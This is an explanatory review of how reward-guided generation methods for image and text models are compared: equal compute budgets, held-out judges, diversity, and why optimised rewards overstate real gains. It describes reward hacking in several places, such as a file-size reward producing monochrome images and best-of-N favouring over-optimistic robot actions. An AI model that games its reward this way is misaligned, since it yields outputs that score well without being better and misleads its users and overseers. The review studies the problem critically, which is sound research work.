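# Fair comparison of reward alignment methods: equal compute, held-out judges, quality and diversity

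## What is reward-guided generation, and what does a claim of improvement contain?

Reward-guided generation is a family of techniques for getting a generative model, usually one that makes images or text, to produce outputs that score higher under a reward model. The reward model is a trained model, or sometimes a fixed rule, that gives each output a number meant to represent quality or human preference. Some techniques retrain the generator, while others leave its weights unchanged and do extra computation each time it produces an output. The base model is the generator before the reward is used to retrain or steer it. Researchers normally report success as an increase in score over the base model or a competing technique.

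Chatbots made the approach famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method as training a language model to follow instructions, training a reward model on human preferences, and then optimising the language model against the reward model. Several groups released comparable reward models for images in 2023.

### How the generators work

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real images in growing amounts, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, with the text prompt as an extra input. One forward pass of the network is called a network evaluation, a common unit of compute for these models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that each image takes dozens to hundreds of steps.

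Flow models, which include newer image generators such as FLUX.1, work similarly but follow a simpler path. In training, a straight line connects a noise sample $x_0$ to a real image $x_1$, so that $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns the velocity along it, $x_1 - x_0$. Generation follows the learned velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$. The standard form adds no randomness along the way, so the same starting noise always gives the same image.

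At any step, the network's output also yields a guess at the finished image. Steering methods depend on this guess because most reward models can only score finished images. Early guesses are poor. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored these guesses along a 40-step run and found that scores were uniformly low for the first 15 steps and clearly separated good images from bad ones only after about 30 steps.

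At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the sampler picks one and appends it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An image's probability is harder to compute with a diffusion model, which is why, as Xu and colleagues explain, the reinforcement learning methods for text did not carry over directly to images.

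### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Annotators look at two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. For ImageReward, they ranked four to nine images per prompt, and Xu and colleagues broke the rankings into pairs. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T,x_i) - f(T,x_j)\big)$$

where $f$ is the score, $T$ the prompt, $x_i$ the preferred image, $x_j$ the other, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. That value is the predicted chance that a person prefers $x_i$. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

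The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and a gain of 0.1 on one reward model can't be compared with a gain of 0.1 on another. The labels are also noisy. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on 65.3% of pairs, and the reward model matched human choices on 65.1%.

### The tilted distribution

Many methods share a stated target. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of output $x$ under the base model and $r(x)$ for its reward. The tilted distribution is

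$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\exp(\lambda r(x))}{Z}$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At $\lambda = 0$ it is the base model. Take two outputs that are equally likely at first and one reward point apart: at $\lambda = 1$ the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at $\lambda = 5$ about 148 times. As $\lambda$ keeps growing, nearly all the probability collects on the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce at all.

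*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives the same distribution by maximising the average reward minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A larger $\lambda$ therefore reduces the penalty for departing from the base model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula for text, with $1/\beta$ in place of $\lambda$.

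### Ways to use a reward

Best-of-N is the simplest method. It draws N outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training and works with any reward that can rank finished outputs. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the tilted distribution. If each of the N candidates gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, all the weight shifts to the top candidate as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

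At each denoising step, gradient guidance scores the current guess at the finished image, computes the direction in which the score rises fastest, and shifts the partial image that way. This requires a differentiable reward, and the backward passes through the networks are slow.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps a population of partial images, called particles. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a loop that advances every particle one step, weights each by its reward, and then resamples, copying promising particles and dropping weak ones. After enough rounds, the whole population may descend from a single particle.

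Search methods try several continuations of a partial output and put more computation into the ones that look best. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) distinguishes local search, which keeps the best candidate at each step, from tree searches that plan over whole sequences of steps.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of outputs. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. With four images and a pass-or-fail reward, a lone pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all four pass, the generator learns nothing from that prompt. The group mean replaces the critic,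 a second network that earlier algorithms needed to predict the expected reward. Flow models follow fixed paths, which give no variation to learn from, so Flow-GRPO adds noise along the way. Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The derivation solves the tilted distribution for the reward, which equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the tuned model's probability and the base model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared, so the loss has the same logistic form as the one for reward models, with the scaled log-ratios in place of the scores. A reward model can still be used to choose the pairs. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025),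 in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, generate several candidates per prompt, use their reward model to select a preferred and a rejected output, and run DPO on the resulting pairs.

### Rewards and benchmarks that recur

ImageReward, Xu and colleagues' model, adds a scoring layer to BLIP, a model of images and text, and was trained on about 137,000 expert comparisons. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 798,090 choices by hired annotators. CLIP is a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. PickScore is also a fine-tuned CLIP, but its data came from users. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where people generated images from their own prompts and marked which of two they liked better. PickScore predicted those choices with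 70.5% accuracy, against 56.8% for guessing and 68.0% for human experts. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the users had in mind.

The aesthetic score usually comes from the LAION predictor, a small network on top of CLIP. According to *ReNO* (2024), it does not take the prompt as input, so an attractive image that doesn't match the prompt can score well. The predictor did no better than guessing on Kirstain and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues' reward model, UnifiedReward, is a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 236,000 preference samples. It handles images and video, and can score one output or choose between two.

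*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether an image matches its prompt and does not score aesthetic quality. Its 553 template prompts ask for certain objects, counts, colours or positions. An image passes only if an object detector and a CLIP colour check find that it meets every requirement. These verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

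Those figures date from 2023, and GenEval has since suffered from benchmark drift, meaning that a fixed automatic judge agrees less with people as the models it grades change. *EPIC* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the 227 outputs of its own method that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190. GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge, and the researchers had an interest in their images passing, but 190 is a large share of the failures. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), GenEval2, a harder successor with 800 prompts, is meant to address both the drift and the near-perfect scores.

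Researchers usually grade text with a language-model judge. They give a language model a question and two answers and ask which answer is better. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

### The parts of a claim

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both score how good an output is. One model can therefore be both the optimised reward and the judge in the same experiment. The optimised reward is the one a method uses to train, steer or select its outputs. The judge grades the outputs for the comparison, and can be a reward model, a language model, a benchmark or people. A judge is held out if it was not used for training, steering, selection, tuning or choosing a checkpoint.

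Papers tend to compress their result into "method A beats method B by x". Written out in full, such a claim fills a row like this invented one, in which A uses gradient guidance and B draws five images from the base model and discards the worst:

| Base model | Optimised reward | Judge | Budget | Prompts | Baseline | Seeds | Outputs returned | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward | ImageReward | A draws 4 images, B draws 5 | 553 from GenEval | B only | 1 | 4, averaged | 0.35 | 0.18 |

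The scores are realistic. While testing their own method, Kim and colleagues measured 0.18 for B's procedure and 0.33 and 0.36 for two gradient-guidance methods.

The budgets look fair when measured in images generated, but not when measured in seconds. The faster of the two guidance methods needed 33 seconds for four images, and in that time B could generate 18. B could then divide 16 of them into four groups of four and return the best of each group. The best of four base-model images averaged at least 0.68 in Kim and colleagues' tests, so B would win easily. A comparison at equal compute gives every method the same stated budget and specifies its unit.

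The number of outputs returned can also reverse the row's result. For a user who wants a single image, B returns the best of five, which should score above 0.68. A wins only if the best of its four images scores higher, which we can't determine from their average of 0.35. The result also depends on the baseline. A's lead doubles against four unselected images from the base model, which averaged about zero, but A loses to Kim and colleagues' own method, which averaged 0.51.

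Now suppose the optimised reward is GenEval's pass-or-fail verdict. This verdict has no useful gradient, so A needs a differentiable substitute, while B runs unchanged.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the base model and its sampler. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a 50-step sampler, Kim and colleagues found that best-of-4 scored higher than SMC on ImageReward, 0.68 to 0.64. With a 100-step sampler, SMC scored higher, 0.83 to 0.74. This is probably because the 50-step sampler adds no noise during sampling. If so, copies of a particle all end as the same image, and resampling only discards candidates.

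With the 50-step sampler, their own method beat best-of-4 on GenEval by 0.535 to 0.520 using Stable Diffusion 1.5, but lost by 0.606 to 0.613 using the larger SDXL. Gaps that small may be due to chance. Each score is based on one image for each of 553 prompts, with a pass rate near one half, so its standard error is about 0.02. A new seed, which changes the starting noise, could reverse the order.

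*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), which proposes no new method, illustrates why the judge and prompts matter. It compared two ways of getting one image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: having a vision-language model select the best of 16 images, or generating a single image with a public version of the model trained by Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward. On 398 new prompts, the trained model led by 9.3 points when an image had to satisfy both a detector and a second vision-language model. Two human checks found smaller leads of 5.5 and 6.5 points, and the second vision-language model alone found no lead.

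The prompts mattered even more. Best-of-16 was about as good as the trained model on the four fifths of prompts that did not ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On the remaining fifth, a person looking through eight base-model images for each prompt found a correct one only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

Bhatnagar also varied the selector, which is the reward that best-of-N optimises. When the two judges also selected the image, the base model matched the trained model at about eight samples, so best-of-16 would have beaten it. When the separate vision-language model selected the image, the base model was still behind the trained model at 32 samples.

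## How do recent papers report their gains?

Researchers who propose a method choose which scores to report and how to measure its compute, and those choices limit what a reader can conclude. Four method papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how much these choices vary, but they can't show how common any practice is. In each paper, the researchers compare their own method, which keeps the base model's weights frozen, with other people's. Papers that retrain the generator with GRPO have their own reporting convention, discussed below.

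*Tree Reward-Aligned Search for Treasure in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents TReASURe, a search method for text. The generator starts from 128 masked tokens and fills them in. At each step, the search picks a masked position in every text it has kept so far and tries the most likely tokens there. It fills the remaining gaps with the generator's best guesses so that the reward model can score a complete text, then keeps the highest-scoring candidates.

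*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) searches for starting noise that leads to a high-scoring image. It tries three algorithms. CoSyNE recombines the best members of a population, while SNES and PGPE shift a probability distribution towards high-scoring noise.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) introduce LiDAR in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*. LiDAR generates a batch of rough images in a few steps each, scores them, and then steers the full-length run towards the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones.

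*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. During generation, the hypernetwork slightly adjusts the generator's weights to suit the prompt and the partial image.

| | Yu and colleagues (TReASURe) | Jajal and colleagues (evolutionary search) | Kim, Shin and colleagues (LiDAR) | Xie and colleagues (HyperAlign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
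| Optimised reward | Grammaticality, toxicity, sentiment or perplexity | ImageReward, CLIP, HPSv2 or JPEG file size | ImageReward in the main results | HPSv2 in the main results |
| Does it supply the headline number? | Yes | Yes | No, GenEval does | It is one of five scores side by side |
| Other judges | None | None | GenEval, CLIP, HPS | Aesthetic score, PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP, GenEval |
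| Unit of compute | Generator passes per step | Optimisation steps, with seconds per step and memory | Seconds and memory | Seconds per image, with GPU-hours of training |
| Best-of-N at the same budget? | Same passes per step, different totals | Yes, counted in images and called random search | Only with and without LiDAR added | No, 300 seconds against 20 |
| Diversity measure | Share of distinct word sequences | Spread of the rewards | Similarity of CLIP embeddings | LPIPS and DINOv2 |
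| Human study | None | None | None | 100 people, 100 prompts |
| Seeds and intervals | None | Significance tests and standard deviations | None | None in the main results |

### When the reward is also the judge

Yu and colleagues grade each text with the same model that guided the search. Three of their rewards are classifiers, and the fourth is perplexity, which is low when the language model GPT-2 XL assigns a text high probability. They maximise toxicity to probe for harmful output. With the smallest version of TReASURe, 98.67% of texts pass the sentiment classifier, against 65.56% for best-of-16.

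A good reason to report scores on the optimised reward is that they show whether the optimiser works. Someone who proposes a better search method must first show that it finds high-scoring outputs, and these scores measure that directly. If the score from a separate judge such as GenEval did not change, the search might have failed, or it might have succeeded with a reward that has little to do with GenEval. Comparing methods' scores on the same reward separates the quality of the search from the quality of the reward model.

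File size is the clearest example. With PGPE, Jajal and colleagues reduced the median JPEG size to 20.2 kB, compared with 105.4 kB for random search. This was a clear success as optimisation, but when they looked at the images, they found that many were monochrome or left out what the prompt had asked for, and they called this reward hacking. The same gap between score and image is easier to miss with ImageReward and HPSv2 because, unlike file size, they are meant to measure quality.

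The defence also depends on what the optimiser is for. Jajal and colleagues aim to maximise the expected reward, so a higher reward is a better result. The other three papers give the tilted distribution as their target. That distribution has a particular average reward at a given $\lambda$, and a sampler that scores above or below it has missed the target. The main results tables in these papers report reward but not distance from the base model, so they can't show whether a sampler has overshot.

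The distinction may matter little in practice for LiDAR, because Kim, Shin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5,000. At that value, if two images are equally likely under the base model but differ by 0.01 reward points, the stated target makes the higher-reward image $e^{50}$ times as likely as the other. This is very close to plain maximisation.

The first two columns of the table therefore show that the searches raised the scores they were built to raise. The size of those gains is not a reliable measure of how much the outputs improved because, as the next section explains, an optimised reward tends to overstate the improvement.

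### Adding other judges

Kim, Shin and colleagues give each score a role before they compare methods. They use ImageReward as the reward that LiDAR optimises, CLIP and HPS as validation metrics, and GenEval as the primary test, much like the usual split of data into training, validation and test sets. Their headline result is that, on SDXL, LiDAR matches the best GenEval score of DATE, a recent gradient-guidance method, while running 9.5 times faster.

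On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older method called Universal Guidance raises ImageReward from about zero to 0.326 but lowers the score on GenEval, one of the extra judges, from 0.426 to 0.355. ImageReward alone would not have shown this decline. LiDAR raises both scores, to 0.384 and 0.478.

The choice of settings makes part of that contrast harder to interpret. For Universal Guidance, Kim, Shin and colleagues used the strength that gave the highest ImageReward, because the validation metrics were best with no guidance. For DATE, they used the strength with the highest ImageReward that did not lower CLIP or HPS. Universal Guidance therefore appears at its most aggressive, and DATE's GenEval score of 0.438 is the more informative comparison for LiDAR's 0.478. GenEval is not fully held out, because the researchers cite its response to $\lambda$ to justify their own setting. But they describe all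 of these choices in an appendix, so readers can check them.

Papers that train image generators with GRPO often separate "in-domain" rewards, which are used in training, from "out-of-domain" rewards, which are not. The names are a little confusing, because "domain" usually refers to the kind of input, and here both groups may grade images for the same prompts. The distinction is still useful because a gain that also appears in the out-of-domain scores is less likely to be a quirk of one reward model. A rise in the in-domain score alone is evidence of how well the optimiser raises the reward used in training.

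Xie and colleagues don't label their columns this way, but their results for FLUX.1 show how it works. Every alignment method optimised HPSv2, so HPSv2 is in-domain and the other four scores are out-of-domain:

| Method | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3072 | 22.26 | 1.023 | 0.2651 | 6.182 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.3527 | 22.08 | 1.135 | 0.2341 | 6.706 |
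| HyperAlign, full version | 0.3611 | 22.37 | 1.251 | 0.2602 | 6.853 |

DanceGRPO, a training method, improves on the base model in two of the out-of-domain scores, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, but falls below it in the other two, PickScore and CLIP. A paper that reported only the first two would make the gain look general, and reporting only the last two would suggest reward hacking. HyperAlign scores better than DanceGRPO on all five scores, but it also falls slightly below the base model on CLIP.

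An "out-of-domain" judge is also not necessarily independent of a method's training. To limit reward hacking, HyperAlign's training includes a term that keeps the generator close to images people preferred in the Pick-a-Pic data. PickScore was trained on the same data, so the preferences behind it also indirectly shaped HyperAlign, even though PickScore would count as out-of-domain by the GRPO convention.

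Some researchers caution against relying on one reward. *G2RPO* (2025), a GRPO method for flow models, warns that training on HPSv2.1 alone invites reward hacking. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of training their hypernetwork on HPSv2 alone, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv2 reached 0.3128, compared with 0.2957 for their full method. But CLIP fell to 0.2496 and PickScore to 20.43, both below the base model's 0.2745 and 20.66. The full method scored 0.2851 on CLIP and 22.01 on PickScore. They chose the full method despite its lower HPSv2 score and published the comparison that explains why.

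### What the compute figures leave out

Yu and colleagues count forward passes through the generator and leave out the reward model because all the methods use it, but some methods call it far more often than others. Best-of-16 calls it 16 times, once per finished text, while TReASURe calls it for every candidate at every step. Under the paper's settings, that works out to about 1,300 calls for the smallest version of TReASURe and 41,000 for the largest.

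Counting generator passes reverses the comparison. The baselines take 1,000 steps per text, so best-of-16 uses 16,000 passes. TReASURe takes 128 steps and uses about 250 passes in its smallest version and 2,000 in its largest. The paper labels both best-of-16 and the largest TReASURe as 16 evaluations because it matches them per step.

Which method uses less compute depends on how much a reward call takes. The smallest TReASURe uses less than best-of-16 unless one call takes more compute than about 12 generator passes. It also scores at least as well on all four rewards, so the efficiency claim looks sound for this version with any reward model that takes little compute to run. For the largest version, the break-even point is only about a third of a pass. A column for reward calls would have let readers see this without doing the arithmetic.

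Jajal and colleagues plot reward against optimisation steps. This shows how many rounds of feedback each method needs, but the work per step differs between methods. In one step, an evolutionary algorithm such as CoSyNE generates and scores 16 images, while the gradient-based method Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) generates one and computes a gradient for it. After 15 steps, CoSyNE has generated 240 images and reached an average ImageReward of 1.61, while DNO has generated 15 and reached 0.71. The plot doesn't show which method would reach the higher reward in equal time.

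Jajal and colleagues do report much of what a reader needs to compare the methods' use of time and memory. The evolutionary methods take 3.5 to 5.5 times less time per step than gradient-based ones when both produce the same number of images, and DNO runs out of memory on an 80 GB GPU with 16 images at once. They also include a result from running DNO for longer that counts against their own method, and they say that gradient-based methods will achieve better alignment if they have enough time.

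Times in seconds are easier to compare, though they depend on the hardware and the code. Kim, Shin and colleagues break their 13.41 seconds for four images into 5.69 for the rough images, 0.65 for scoring them and 7.07 for the final run. Anyone with a slower reward model can replace the 0.65 and recalculate the total. The paper also reports memory use, which is about three times higher for gradient guidance than for ordinary sampling.

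Xie and colleagues report that the full version of HyperAlign takes 20 seconds per FLUX image, against 15 for the base model, and that training the hypernetwork took 12 GPU-hours. They report 300 seconds per image for best-of-20, so the compute used for training could produce about 144 best-of-20 images. Training accounts for most of the compute if a user generates a few dozen images, but a negligible share if a service generates millions.

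### Where best-of-N appears

Jajal and colleagues include best-of-N as a baseline, which they call random search. It draws 240 images per prompt, as many as the evolutionary algorithms, and records the best. It scores 1.41 on ImageReward, below CoSyNE (1.61) but above SNES (1.39) and PGPE (1.26). They write in their summary that evolutionary algorithms outperform the baselines on all four rewards, but this is true only of the best of the three algorithms.

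They also report the median reward of the best population each method reached. CoSyNE's lead over random search is much larger on this measure, 1.38 against 0.38. The median matters to a user who wants several good images instead of one.

Kim, Shin and colleagues leave best-of-N out of their main comparison because it returns one image while LiDAR returns four. The distinction is reasonable. In a separate table, best-of-4 scores 0.739 on ImageReward, and selecting the best of four LiDAR images scores 0.969. They also plot these combinations against time. LiDAR can therefore improve a best-of-N system, but readers can't tell from the main table alone whether to use LiDAR or simply draw more images.

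In Xie and colleagues' FLUX comparison, best-of-20 takes 15 times as long per image as HyperAlign but scores lower on HPSv2 (0.3114 vs. 0.3611). Excluding training, the unequal budget favours best-of-20, which strengthens HyperAlign's result on that reward. Best-of-20 scores higher on CLIP (0.2668 vs. 0.2602).

### Diversity, people and chance

All four papers discuss diversity, but their measures capture different things. Yu and colleagues measure the share of word sequences that are distinct and describe the loss as marginal, which is fair for many of their settings. When the largest TReASURe optimises perplexity, however, the share of distinct three-word sequences falls from 94.00% to 61.77%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so some of the drop in perplexity, from 80.58 to 5.11, probably comes from repetition. Five of TReASURe's 20 rows in the diversity table match baseline rows exactly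 in all three columns, which looks like a copying error.

Jajal and colleagues use the spread of rewards as a proxy for diversity. This is a weak proxy because two very different pictures can have the same reward. They also print sets of sample images and point out that CoSyNE's populations quickly come to look alike. Kim, Shin and colleagues compare images directly in CLIP's embedding space and report that diversity falls as they increase either $\lambda$ or the number of rough images.

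Xie and colleagues ran the most detailed check of diversity, generating 50 images per prompt. On LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, the base model scores 0.538, HyperAlign 0.497, DanceGRPO 0.466 and MixGRPO, another training method, 0.390. HyperAlign loses some diversity, but less than DanceGRPO and MixGRPO. The four rank in the same order when similarity is measured with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model.

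Xie and colleagues are also the only one of the four groups to test human preferences. One hundred participants chose among images for 100 prompts, judging general preference, visual appeal and fit to the prompt, and HyperAlign came out ahead of four other alignment methods. This is valuable evidence that people can see its lead over those methods. The four did not include the base FLUX model or best-of-20, so the study does not show whether people prefer HyperAlign's images to images from either.

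Only Jajal and colleagues test whether their results could be due to chance. They compare each evolutionary result with random search using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and mark the 8 of 84 results that are not significant. A significant difference can favor random search, as on ImageReward, where PGPE scores 1.26 and random search 1.41. They do not test CoSyNE against the other baselines. Readers can roughly estimate the sampling error in TReASURe's scores. Each score is based on 300 texts, so a pass rate near 78% has a standard error of at least about 2.4 percentage points, and probably more because groups of 20 texts share a prompt. TReASURe's 33-point lead in sentiment is far larger than that error, but its lead over best-of-16 in grammaticality, 77.67% to 77.56%, is too small to distinguish from chance.

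## Why does a reward overstate the improvement it was used to produce?

A reward model's score for an output is part quality and part error. Any method that optimizes for high scores favors both good outputs and outputs that the reward model overrates, so the average score rises by more than the average quality. This happens even in best-of-N, and even when the reward model's errors average out to zero.

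### A model in which half the gain is error

Suppose each output has a true quality $q$ and the reward model adds an error $e$, so the reward is $r = q + e$. Let $q$ and $e$ be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward then has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$.

The largest of four standard normal draws averages 1.029, so best-of-4 raises the reward by $1.029 \times \sqrt{2} = 1.46$ on average. The reward is the sum of quality and error, which have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that increase and quality rises by only 0.73. With best-of-16, the reward rises by 2.50 and quality by 1.25.

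This imaginary reward model is fairly good, scoring the better of two random outputs higher 75% of the time. The real reward models described earlier matched human choices about 65% to 70% of the time, but some of the mismatches come from noise in the human choices, so those figures don't convert directly into a share of real gain.

When quality and error have different variances, the real share of the gain is

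$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

For example, if the variance of the error is a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

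Testing on new prompts, the usual guard against overfitting, doesn't remove the overstatement. On a new prompt, best-of-4 draws four new outputs and keeps the one with the highest $q + e$, so the reward again rises by 1.46 and quality by 0.73. Scoring the chosen output a second time doesn't help either, because the reward model gives the same output the same score. The measured gain falls to 0.73 only if the judge's errors are unrelated to those of the optimised reward. A judge that shares some of those errors gives a gain between 0.73 and 1.46.

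### When quality stalls or falls

In the normal model, more selection always helps, because quality keeps rising at half the rate of the reward. Real rewards can behave worse. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where quality has a maximum, as it does for a program that either passes its tests or fails. In that case, whether more selection helps depends on how quickly reward errors become rarer as they get larger.

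Two outputs can get the same very high score when one has a quality of 1 and the other has a quality of 0 but an error one point larger. If the larger error is much rarer than the smaller one, the score is more likely to have come from the better output. If it is almost as common, the score is only weak evidence of quality.

| Distribution of errors | How much rarer is an error one point larger? | Quality of the chosen output as N grows |
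|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 times from 4 to 5, and more for larger errors | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace | 2.7 times at any size | Levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Hardly at all for very large errors | Returns to the base model's average |
| Normal, with the widest spread for bad outputs | Depends on the output | Can fall below the base model's average |

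The last row changes the normal model only slightly, but the effect is large. If the reward model is least consistent on bad outputs, the most extreme scores come mostly from bad outputs. In one simulation, quality fell as N grew even though the reward's overall ranking accuracy was 0.828. Accuracy on ordinary pairs gives little protection against this because best-of-N depends on the top of the score distribution. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time.

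A penalty on KL divergence does not reliably solve the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and gaining almost no quality. It can do this by rarely producing outputs whose reward is far too high. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps raising quality, provided quality has no maximum.

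Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the Starling 7B reward model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. This is fairly reassuring because it suggests that the reward model's errors are light-tailed too, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were on a programming benchmark. For three of those six reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered correctness by 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points. Selecting by reward therefore rarely reduced correctness with up to 32 answers per prompt, but these tests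 can't rule out that it would with more.

Optimisation also changes the outputs that the reward model grades. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it in answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes strong optimisation as pushing outputs into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered. The reward model's errors there may be much larger than those measured on ordinary outputs.

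### The overoptimisation curves

Measuring how far reward and quality diverge requires many quality measurements at different strengths of optimisation, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which in this experiment is true quality by definition.

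They measured the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-N, a short calculation gives it. Let $u$ be the share of base-model outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

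This gives 0.636 nats for N = 4 and 1.835 nats for N = 16. The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so selecting by file size moves the outputs as far from the base model as selecting by a perfect measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, while *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) give it as an upper bound. The difference matters when outputs repeat. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, most of the samples in best-of-16 are identical, so the real divergence is well below 1.835.

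With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and drops below the base model's after $d = \alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in line with $d$.

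The normal model corresponds to the best-of-N formula with $\beta$ close to zero, because its quality gain is almost linear in $d$. The gain divided by $d$ is 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.92 at N = 16. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores started to fall at a larger $d$.

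In one of their examples, the question is what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a lower gold score. Results for single questions are erratic, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a pothole, and its gold score was slightly above the sponge's.

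The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, also predicted the gold scores well when the experiment was extended to N = 60,000. The experiment's main weakness is that the gold reward model, like the proxies, is a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, so it may share errors with them that people would notice.

Later work supports the general picture and adds detail:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores.
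- *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same drift for models that control robots. As N grows, selection increasingly favours actions with over-optimistic scores. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions at N = 75 helped only a little, raising safe completion from 44.5% to 45.8% in one noise setting.
- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law.

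Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable quality gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation doesn't increase this gain without more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

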